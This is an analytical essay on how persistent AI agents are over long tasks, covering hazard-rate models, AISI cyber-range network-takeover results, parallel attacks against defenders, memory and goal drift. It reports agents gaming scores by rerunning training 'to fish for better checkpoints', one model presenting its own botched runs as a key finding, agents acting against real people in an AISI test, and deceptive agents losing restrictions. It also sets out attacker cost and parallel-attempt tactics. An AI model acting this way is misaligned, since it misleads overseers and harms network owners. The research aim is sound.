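Zhao shows that time-horizon curves don't support this conclusion, partly because they pool easy and hard tasks, a problem Ord had warned about in 2025. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent then completes about 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate fitted to the one-hour result alone would predict only 6% for eight-hour tasks. The hazard rate therefore seems to fall, though it is constant on every task, because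 the agent fails nearly all the hard eight-hour tasks and almost all its successes at that length come from easy ones.

Zhao goes further than Ord's warning and shows that the same curve could even come from tasks on which the hazard rate rises. In Zhao's model, the chance of success on one task is

exp[−Z(t/s)^k],

where Z is the difficulty of that task and k describes how the hazard rate changes within it. Averaging over tasks with different values of Z gives the horizon curve. Zhao proves that a logistic horizon curve with steepness β could come from any value of k that is at least β.

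A curve with β = 0.8 is compatible with a falling hazard rate (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2). All three produce exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind wouldn't tell them apart. No value of β can show that the hazard rate falls, but if β is above 1, so that the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, k must also be above 1 and the hazard rate must rise.

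### Running the same task twice

METR's data contain more information than the curve because agents attempted each task several times. The chance that two independent runs of a task both succeed is exp[−2Z(t/s)^k], which equals the chance that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long.

With a constant hazard rate, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If the hazard rate rises during a run, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two fresh one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run. If it falls, the single long run is safer. The table shows the effect on the horizon curve when β = 0.8.

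| Hazard rate within a task | k | Two successes are as hard as one on a task this many times as long | Chance that both runs succeed at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 2.4 | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 2.0 | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 1.4 | 43% |

Agreement between runs indicates how much tasks differ in difficulty. Large differences flatten the horizon curve, so if the curve is fairly steep despite them, success on each individual task must fall steeply with length. In Zhao's model, this means a rising hazard rate.

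METR reports strong agreement between GPT-5's repeated runs on the same task. On tasks near its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, two runs would both succeed on about 42% of the tasks. This rough estimate is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the others.

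Zhao used the method to estimate 1/k from both public releases of METR's data, which contain tens of thousands of runs. The value of 1/k is above 1 if the hazard rate falls and below 1 if it rises. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval was entirely above 1, so the data gave no evidence of a falling hazard rate.

For the five strongest models in the older release, the whole interval was below 1, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. GPT-5's estimate was about 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54), which means that succeeding twice on a task was only as hard for it as succeeding once on a task 23% longer.

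The newer release gave less consistent results. With all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1. Only five of the ten had enough runs from different times to compare, and three of those had intervals below 1. When Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human completion times, none of the ten had an interval below 1. Zhao could not identify the reason. The newest models in the analysis were from early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, so the hazard rates of later models are uncertain.

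The method also depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. Runs of the same task must be independent. If a server fault spoils several runs at once, their results will agree for reasons unrelated to the task, and the hazard rate will seem to rise. Comparing runs from different times avoids this unless the fault lasts. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, METR must not have repeated some tasks more often because of their results, and the horizon curve must have the logistic shape. Random error in measuring human times would tend to hide a rising hazard rate rather than create one. Zhao made no correction for testing many models, so a few intervals may be below 1 by chance.

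Separating endurance from skill depends most on a further assumption, that a task of length t is like the first t minutes of a longer task. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so its data can't test this assumption, and it seems doubtful. Spending eight hours making a program run faster isn't a longer version of picking out a shell script. Without this assumption, Zhao's result shows only that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time they take people, which could be entirely due to skill.

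### Making every step the same

A test can avoid this problem by keeping the difficulty of each step fixed and changing only the number of steps. Sinha and colleagues did this by having models keep a running total. In their main experiment, seven open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters had to answer without reasoning first.

The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Scoring only the final answer would have shown that a run failed, but not whether later steps went worse than earlier ones. Scoring each turn revealed a decline in accuracy, likely because the growing text confused the models or because they imitated their own mistakes.

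To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, the models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Three much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect on turn 100 with a correct history, so greater size largely solved the problem of length. But they too became less accurate when the history contained errors, so greater size did not stop models from imitating earlier mistakes.

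Sinha and colleagues also found this imitation in three more realistic agent tests, including online shopping and household tasks in a simulated home. Removing the earlier turns reduced the imitation. Telling the models to check their answers didn't eliminate it completely.

Reasoning had a much larger effect. On turn 100, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate with a history of only wrong answers as with a correct one. Their training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Or they may have started afresh each turn, because the test removed their earlier reasoning. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The difference matters for agents that need to remember their earlier reasoning, since they can't start afresh each turn.

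The researchers also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Even the large models completed at most six without reasoning, while results with reasoning varied widely. The last column below gives the accuracy per addition that each result would imply if accuracy were constant and any error caused the whole task to fail.

| Model, with reasoning | Additions completed in one turn | Implied accuracy per addition |
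|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 could handle tasks 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could, as one would expect if endurance reflected only very small differences in skill. The results don't prove this, because the researchers measured only the length at which each model's accuracy dropped, not whether its errors became more common along the way.

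The limit of six additions may no longer hold for newer models, because GPT-6 Astra, even without written reasoning, did much better on tasks that need several reasoning steps in a row, such as chains of look-ups. That test didn't plant errors in the model's history, so it doesn't show whether the newest models still imitate their mistakes. In one of the controlled experiments Zhao cites, Serval (2026) tries to separate three parts of a long task: recognising duplicates, processing each item and keeping count.

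The inclination to continue needs a separate test. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* used a version of the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward or wait for a larger one. Waiting requires the same simple action every time, so the task takes little skill. About 6% of the agents took the small reward at the start, and roughly one in six had taken it by the end. If 6% of the remaining agents had taken it at every step, the total would have been about 70%.

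The hazard rate in this test therefore seems to have fallen sharply. But the result combines eight families of models in 64 set-ups, so Zhao's argument applies here too. The rate may have fallen because impatient agents dropped out early and left the patient ones, even if no agent became more patient as it waited.

### What a better test would need

An evaluator would need to observe the same task at several lengths to separate endurance from skill. Suppose an agent has to update the files of a large program one by one, and each change must work with all the earlier ones. The evaluator could score the first 10 files, the first 100 and the first 1,000 in repeated runs, and check each change separately. Files of similar difficulty, or a different file order in each run, would keep failures on hard files near the end from being mistaken for a loss of endurance.

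The evaluator could then give a fresh copy of the agent a correct version of the work at file 900 and compare it with an agent that had done the first 899 itself. If both were equally accurate on the remaining files, the long run had not reduced accuracy. If the fresh copy did better, the evaluator could repeat the comparison with planted mistakes, or with the original agent's notes removed, to find out why. Zhao also recommends planting errors in repeated runs of a task at several lengths, which could separate the effects of differences in difficulty, imitation of mistakes, and the ability to recover.

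Runs should continue after an error so that the agent can try to correct it. The evaluator should also record whether each run ended because the agent made a fatal mistake, chose to stop or ran out of budget. Otherwise an agent that gives up easily would look the same as one that becomes less accurate.

Small changes in accuracy matter over a long task, but detecting them takes a lot of data. If the error rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2% per step between the start and end of a run, and errors were independent, an evaluator would need to score about 24,000 early steps and 24,000 late steps across all runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Scoring the first and last hundred steps of each run, that would take about 240 runs, compared with METR's six per task.

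Choosing the task involves a compromise. A task made of identical units is easy to lengthen, but an agent could often do each unit separately, which is why METR doesn't count such work as a long task. A research project is harder to split up, but its later hours involve very different work from its first. Updating a program whose files depend on one another is somewhere in between. The evaluator can stop after any number of files, and the agent still has to keep track of what it has done.

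## How much more do agents achieve with more time and more attempts?

Researchers can also study persistence by keeping the task the same and changing how long the agent may keep trying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, does this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that agents can safely attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network and requires 32 steps to take over. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has 7 steps. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, and the designers have planted weaknesses in it.

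### Ten times the budget, or a better model

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. The relationship was log-linear, which means that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and it showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs money to raise a budget, but no technical knowledge. A run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

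With the budget held at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. This is the most direct comparison available between the effects of longer effort and better models, because the task was the same. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives an average for Opus 4.6 at the larger budget that is roughly consistent with a 59% gain.

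| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 | 16 |

Model improvements over eighteen months added about eight steps, and increasing the budget tenfold then added about six more. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because eighteen months and tenfold are arbitrary amounts. An attacker can also increase the budget immediately, but has to wait for better models to be released.

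The missing result for GPT-4o at the larger budget is a bigger problem. Suppose GPT-4o would also have gained 59%, reaching 2.7 steps. The budget would then account for one of the 14 steps between GPT-4o's result and Opus 4.6's best if the attacker raised the budget before changing models, but six if the attacker changed models first. GPT-4o might well have gained even less, since AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits. Because a larger budget helps skilled agents most, there is no single way to divide the progress between the budget and the model.

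The comparison at 10 million tokens doesn't isolate per-step skill either. A newer model may get further because it does each step better, stays on course longer or wastes fewer tokens. GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that the trajectories alone don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or can't sustain a long plan.

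Some steps also take much more work than others. The best run in the original study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (it now estimates 20 hours for the whole attack). The last ten steps therefore contained more than half the work. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining six steps with each tenfold increase in tokens, it would need several hundred times the 100-million-token budget to finish, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars per run. It would probably need even more, because the late steps take people much longer.

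### Results since April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6, finished the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, so changing the model added as many steps as the tenfold budget increase had. It was still improving when the tokens ran out. GPT-5.5 also finished the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, and became the first model to complete the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The models in the original study had averaged at most 1.4 of the industrial range's 7 steps.

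AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, and had resumed most testing by October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its hardest cyber range so far is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional research company, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards against misuse switched off, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

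Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half the time, while GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half its runs. The better model therefore depended less on long runs. GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed because it had too little time or because it was not capable enough. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

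*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, separately compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. The success rate rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra on short network-attack tasks, from 85% to 100% on short tasks about finding and exploiting flaws, and from 27% to 59% on long scenarios with many stages. The larger gain on the long scenarios suggests greater endurance, though it may have another explanation.

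Small improvements in skill could produce that jump without any change in endurance. In a twelve-step task with no recovery from errors, raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 96% raises the chance of finishing from 28% to 61%. GPT-6 Astra also solved 86 of 226 harder tasks on real software and devices, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so the short tasks were probably too easy to show the full gain in skill. Still, Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces the long scenarios, describes models that do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or repair their own errors, a weakness that single-task tests can't detect, whatever its cause.

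### Tasks that only long runs solved

AISI and Irregular also tested whether larger budgets let agents solve new tasks, using models released before and during November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes budgets of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular, 10 to 50 times what evaluators usually allowed. A harness condensed earlier work so that the agents could keep track of more of their history.

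Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The larger budgets helped older models somewhat and newer ones more. Evaluators once had good reason to use small budgets, because many models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from setbacks, so extra tokens mostly added cost. As models became better at using long runs, tests with small budgets began to understate what they could do.

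AISI later tested GPT-5.5 on its six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. An evaluator who saw only the capped result might have concluded that the sixth task needed a more skilled model.

Long runs were fairly cheap. AISI's averaged about $10 at 50 million tokens, and all cost less than $60. But because success rises with the logarithm of the budget, each further improvement costs twice as much as the last. Irregular therefore proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this cost fell at first as the budget grew, since very short runs rarely succeed. It later rose because the extra tokens went mostly to runs in which the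 agent had already made a fatal mistake or was following a hopeless route. An attacker with limited money would do best to stop each run near the budget where the cost per success is lowest, then start a new one.

These results may not apply outside cybersecurity. AISI notes that METR's work suggests gains may not continue at high budgets on all software engineering tasks. AISI also couldn't say how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the model.

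### One long run, many short runs or a team

An attacker with 100 million tokens could spend them on one long run or on ten short runs of 10 million each. The short runs could happen at the same time, but each would have to start at step 1. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in a long run, so the best of ten short runs would have to beat the short-run average by six steps to match that. But a fresh run doesn't carry over earlier mistakes, which a long run might repeat.

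The choice between one long run and many short ones depends on whether failures are independent. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is also enough for 25 short runs. These would raise the score to 72% if each run had an independent 5% chance of success, but leave it at 5% if the model always failed on the same tasks.

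AISI cautions that it made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, so short runs may have had a small chance of solving the tasks that only long runs solved. A fairer test would compare one run of 50 million tokens with five runs of 10 million.

AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 71 of these runs would cost as much as one with Opus 4.6. But V4-Pro gets less far on the corporate range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.6, and seventy more attempts would help little if V4-Pro always stalls at the same step. By contrast, a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, as Mythos Preview did, would have a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs.

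Agents can avoid some of the duplication by sharing what they find. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested a single agent, several agents working in parallel without contact, and a team with a shared channel. They chose the team for their most realistic tests with defenders because it could coordinate work across different parts of a network. Agents may not need to be on the same team, since RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model building on progress left by a different model.

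A team of agents can do a lot of work in a short time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If every agent worked the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. Mathematics suits this approach because agents can explore many ideas at once, a computer can check a proof, and a failed idea doesn't make the next one harder to try.

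The saving depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. If one agent would need T hours, and a fraction s of the work can't be divided, N agents need at least

T[s + (1 − s)/N]

hours. Suppose a job would take one agent 1,000 hours, 10 of which must come in sequence. A hundred agents could finish it in about 20 hours. Ten thousand could finish it in just over 10, so the other 9,900 agents save only about half the time. Breaking into a network is often sequential, because an agent may not know what the third machine requires until it controls the second. Extra agents can try different ways into the second machine, but they can't start on a third that nobody has found.

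### When waiting is unavoidable

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says that a full cyber operation may take experts weeks or months, and mentions a recent case in which a swarm of agents sustained an intrusion for several days. How much agents could shorten such operations depends on how much of that time is spent working rather than waiting. A thousand agents can share the work of reading a million lines of code, but if they need an administrator to log in, they all have to wait until that happens. They would also have to wait for a flaw that will appear only in the next software update, or for a person whose trust takes months of ordinary conversation to win.

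Token budgets are a poor measure of long-term patience. An agent that checks a server once a day for a year may use fewer tokens than one that works continuously for an afternoon. The range tests measure sustained work over hours or days. An agent that did well in them might still lose track of its goal during a month with little to do, or fail to consider waiting in the first place.

Agents can sometimes succeed without a long series of attempts by making many at once, before defenders can respond. The earlier intruder, with a 1% chance of success per attempt and a 10% chance of discovery after each failure, had only a 9% chance of eventual success. If the defenders need an hour to respond, and a hundred copies each make one independent attempt in the first minute, the response comes too late to stop any of them. The chance that at least one copy succeeds is then 63%.

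The advantage of making many attempts at once disappears if the system locks automatically after a few failures. A sudden burst is also much easier to notice than one attempt a week, so an intruder who wants to stay inside afterwards may still prefer to go slowly. Parallel attempts are therefore a better substitute for patience when the attacker needs only brief access or spreads the attempts across many targets that don't share warnings.

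### What changes when someone is defending

AISI's first two ranges had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. A failed attempt only used up tokens, so the gains from larger budgets are close to the best case for persistence. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems investigating alerts. A setup error also gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The Zero Energy result shows that agents could get through stronger barriers, but not that they could do so unnoticed for 15 or 42 hours.

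Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had AI agents defend a network by strengthening it, watching for intruders and responding while another agent attacked. On two test networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacker captured every target when nobody was defending and none against the most effective defence. But those sessions lasted only an hour, so they don't show whether the defence would have held against an attacker that kept trying for a week.

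The researchers also used more realistic exercises with no time limit. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. In a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace and reduced the number of machines it took by 45%. The slowdown alone would matter little against an agent that kept working three times as long, unless defenders used the extra time to remove it.

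In the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model did. But it failed to replace compromised passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. The discovery formula is based on the assumption that detection ends a campaign, but here a persistent agent could carry on after being detected.

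An agent can get further into a network without getting better at hiding. In Irregular's comparison, success on long scenarios more than doubled from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but success on short tasks about evading detection only rose from 51% to 52%. If that holds more widely, a long run could give such an agent more chances to get caught as well as more chances to succeed.

*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) calls the lack of evidence on how agents perform against active defenders a critical gap, and RAND also recommends testing agents against them. The most useful test for judging persistence would repeat AISI's comparison of 10 million and 100 million tokens with defenders present. If each failure carries a substantial risk that the agent will be removed, progress should level off well before the token budget runs out. If progress continues at the same rate as without defenders, the agent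 can fail nearly as often without being removed as it could on an undefended network.

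## Do agents learn from failed attempts and stay on course for weeks?

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. During a run, the window holds the instructions, the agent's actions and their results, and a long run produces more text than fits. Running an agent doesn't normally retrain the model, so once a failed attempt has dropped out of the window, the agent can learn from it only through a record outside the model.

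### How work carries over, and what goes missing

One such record is a summary. When the window is nearly full, the harness has the model summarize its earlier work and continue from the summary. The model can leave out details that seem unnecessary at the time, such as the exact wording of an error message or a rule that hasn't come up for hours. Later summaries condense earlier ones, so a lost detail rarely comes back. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has only a 36% chance of surviving twenty.

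An agent can also write notes in a file, which stay the same unless something changes them. But it may leave out something that turns out to matter or forget to open the file, and the notes can go out of date.

Some harnesses store lessons from finished runs and supply them for later tasks. These lessons are distorted mainly by guesses about why a run succeeded or failed. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a finished run usually comes with a single label, success or failure, which doesn't show which of its many actions made the difference. In one simulated household task, the stored rule was that the job was done once an object sat beside a lit lamp. The rule contradicted the run it was drawn from, and an agent that followed it failed a task it could solve without any memory.

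Finally, an agent leaves traces in its surroundings, such as a half-written program or a changed setting. A later agent can use these even if it has no memory of its own, but it may not be able to tell from them whether the earlier agent succeeded or why it stopped.

### Does a record of failures help?

An agent that fails once might succeed on a second try by luck, so an experiment on learning has to separate learning from luck. Lee and colleagues did this with simulated household chores, science experiments, crafting puzzles, and office and shop tasks. An agent attempted a set of training tasks without memory, and the researchers turned those runs into lessons. They then tested the agent on new tasks of similar kinds, with and without the lessons. They also reran it without memory to see how much the results changed by chance.

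| Memory | Average score | Success on tasks it usually failed without memory, compared with a rerun | Failure on tasks it usually solved without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | no difference | 9.7% |
| Three older methods | 80.3 to 81.7 | 7 to 14 points higher | similar or higher |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 27 points higher | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to the original runs | 90.2 | 35 points higher | 4.5% |

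The reruns had the same number of attempts, so the gains came from the lessons. In the two benchmarks where the researchers tested them separately, lessons from failed runs helped more than lessons from successful ones, and both together helped most. Avoiding dead ends was only part of the benefit. The linked runs gave their largest advantage, about 17 points over the lessons alone, when a blocked agent went back to look up a specific fact.

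Learning from failures was also riskier. Agents that had only lessons from failed runs, without the runs themselves, failed about 9% of the tasks they could normally solve. Across all methods, an AI judge examined 355 failures on tasks the agent had always solved without memory and traced 52% of them to a stored lesson, most often because the lesson was wrong.

This experiment tested whether lessons carry over to similar tasks. An intruder facing a particular barrier needs to learn from failing at that same barrier, and the evidence on this is much less favorable to memory. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle in which screws hold boards in place and the player has to move the screws into a few free holes to release the boards. Moving a screw without releasing a board uses up a hole, and when no holes are left the level is lost, without any notice to the player.

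The researchers took 24 levels that GPT-5.6 Sol had lost and restarted each one in three ways: with the earlier attempt erased, with its full history kept, and with a summary the agent had written. They repeated part of the experiment with two related models. None of the 126 retries succeeded, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as before. Agents with the full history returned to that dead end at least as often as agents with no history.

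The summaries suggest why. All 24 gave missed clicks or missing information as the cause of failure. None mentioned running out of holes, and 15 advised resuming the failed attempt. In terms of the earlier discovery formula, these agents learned nothing from their failures, so their chance of success didn't rise.

Newer models may do somewhat better. On another hard level of the same puzzle, GPT-6 Astra, which could also run code, repeated one dead end in its first five attempts and succeeded on the eighth. A human player changed the opening after one failure and succeeded on the third attempt. This is only an illustration, since it compares a single run of each.

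The two studies are compatible if an agent learns from failure only when it can work out the cause. A rejected command often comes with an error message, but the fatal move in the puzzle came several moves before the trouble appeared. An agent's ability to carry lessons from one attempt to the next would then depend partly on how well it diagnoses failures, which would make it harder to treat persistence as a wholly separate risk factor.

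*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on sequences of tasks that required choosing the right tools, with no memory, memories of failures, memories of successes, or both. Agents with only memories of success chose tools more precisely and finished in fewer turns than agents with only memories of failure. An agent that remembered both split a three-part request into separate searches and found tools for every part.

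Past success can also mislead an agent when its surroundings change. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks where their earlier experience was out of date. After doing the earlier task themselves, agents succeeded 46% of the time, and only 30% checked that their first change had worked. Among agents given a hand-written history that included such a check, 84% copied the check and 88% succeeded. Experiments that supply hand-written memories may therefore make agents look better at using experience than they are.

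### Picking up where another agent stopped

An agent can also benefit from another agent's work. In RAND's hacking challenges, a model that built on another's progress saved time and money, though probably not much money, since all the challenges together cost less than $20. RAND is concerned about real systems that have been only partly repaired after an attack. A later agent might get in faster and more cheaply than tests on clean systems suggest, and investigators would find it harder to tell who did what.

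A similar case occurred in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. An OpenAI model posted a new technique to the contest's website. OpenAI withdrew the post, but says other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of them after finding the post and building on it.

Neither case is a controlled comparison, but both show that a group of agents can have carry-over memory without any agent keeping a record for the others. Measuring persistence one agent at a time would miss this. A defender who removes an intruder but leaves its tools and changed settings may make the next intruder's work easier.

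### Simulated years

*Vending-Bench* (2025), a test from Andon Labs, has agents run a simulated vending machine business. Ordering, stocking and pricing are each simple, so if an agent's performance declines during a run, the cause should mostly be difficulty keeping up the work over a long time. In some runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made more money than the human baseline, but their results varied more than a person's would.

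Every model also had runs that went badly wrong. The Decoder reports that in a typical case, an agent believed an order had arrived when it hadn't, then got stuck in a loop or abandoned the business. This happened regardless of the size of the context window. A larger window doesn't help much if the agent has recorded something false, especially since errors tend to lead to more errors.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor to Vending-Bench, which lasts a simulated year, uses many millions of tokens and adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent. Each model runs the business five times. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) gives the length as 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer in the other benchmarks he lists.

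That is about five or six turns per simulated day. If each turn took 15 seconds, the simulated year would take about eight hours. The test therefore measures whether an agent stays coherent over thousands of decisions, which is difficult. It is only weak evidence of how an agent would perform over a real year, in which software changes, passwords expire and the agent may have nothing to do for weeks.

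*MerchantBench* is a newer simulation of running an online shop for a year. Over 48 runs with eight models, the best combination of model and harness finished with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. *MerchantBench* describes agents that gradually stopped acting, paid attention to fewer parts of the business, or failed to respond to delayed feedback. Some used their memory to reinforce wrong assumptions.

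These failures may be harder to notice than the loops of early 2025, because an agent that has stopped reordering stock can look much like one waiting for a delivery. The tests differ, so this comparison doesn't measure progress.

### Does the goal itself drift?

An agent may keep working competently but end up pursuing a different goal from the one it was assigned. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) calls this goal drift. It measures drift as a departure from the agent's normal behavior, either when other goals compete with the assigned one or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to the assigned one. For example, an agent told to raise money for a project might carry on raising money after the project has enough. All the agents tested drifted to some extent, and they drifted more as they became more likely to continue patterns from earlier in the context.

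Newer models are better at resisting direct pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had agents maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund, and recent models mostly kept to that goal when other messages pushed them away from it. But when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too. This could matter whenever a user starts a job with a cheap model and hands it to a better one.

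Less drift makes an agent more likely to do what its user asked, but it also makes a deceptive agent more able to carry out a long plan. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents' inability to hold to a goal over long contexts currently limits the risk from deceptive ones.

### Real days and months

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in company offices, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). None had been running for much more than six months, because they all came after the release of *Vending-Bench* that February. Petersson describes later projects in which agents run cafes, shops and radio stations.

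This is real elapsed time, but people were involved in the work. An agent could pay Andon Labs' staff to help with orders and restocking, and customers could send it messages. People who notice an empty shelf can put an agent back on course, so it is difficult to tell how long the agent would have managed alone. Nobody can rerun the same months with another model either, though Petersson proposes turning the operating records into repeatable tests.

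In a controlled test that ran for six days in real time, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with $3,000 of computing credit for each. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the agent completed hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors it couldn't fix. But the researchers who wrote the papers scored its work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

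By the definition used here, the agent had considerable endurance but rarely tried again by a new route. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, it gave up its most ambitious aims within the first day of both runs and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. When its own reviews found problems, it added caveats to the results. Both runs ended with hours left and less than half the budget for model use spent, although the instructions had encouraged the agent to use that budget.

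### Relying on the first attempt

Newer models show a similar weakness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

An agent that doesn't recognize a failure has no reason to try again. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too small a token budget. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If a harness had stored that conclusion as a lesson, later agents could have inherited the mistake.

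Agents can also keep trying without learning from their failures. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better training method. When progress stalled, both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5.1, a later model that had probably seen a good solution during its own training, began to implement it but dropped it after several disappointing experiments.

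This is good evidence that agents in late 2026 were not reliably persistent in open-ended research. It is weaker evidence about their persistence in breaking into computers, where an agent can usually tell whether it got in. The agents may also have stopped early partly because they were not inclined to continue, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

### Keeping the goal and losing the restriction

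OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though it gave no figures. It trained a model specifically to remember them, and that model stayed within its user's wishes for longer. The original weakness is evidence against strong persistence if the agent forgets its goal, but an agent that forgets a restriction can be as persistent as before and more dangerous.

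Restrictions are probably easier to lose than goals. Nearly every step of a job involves its goal, while a rule against contacting customers might not come up for days. Suppose each summary keeps the goal with 99.9% probability and the restriction with 95% probability, independently. After twenty summaries, the chances are as follows:

| What remains | Chance |
|---|---|
| Goal and restriction | 35% |
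| Goal only | 63% |
| Restriction only | 1% |
| Neither | 1% |

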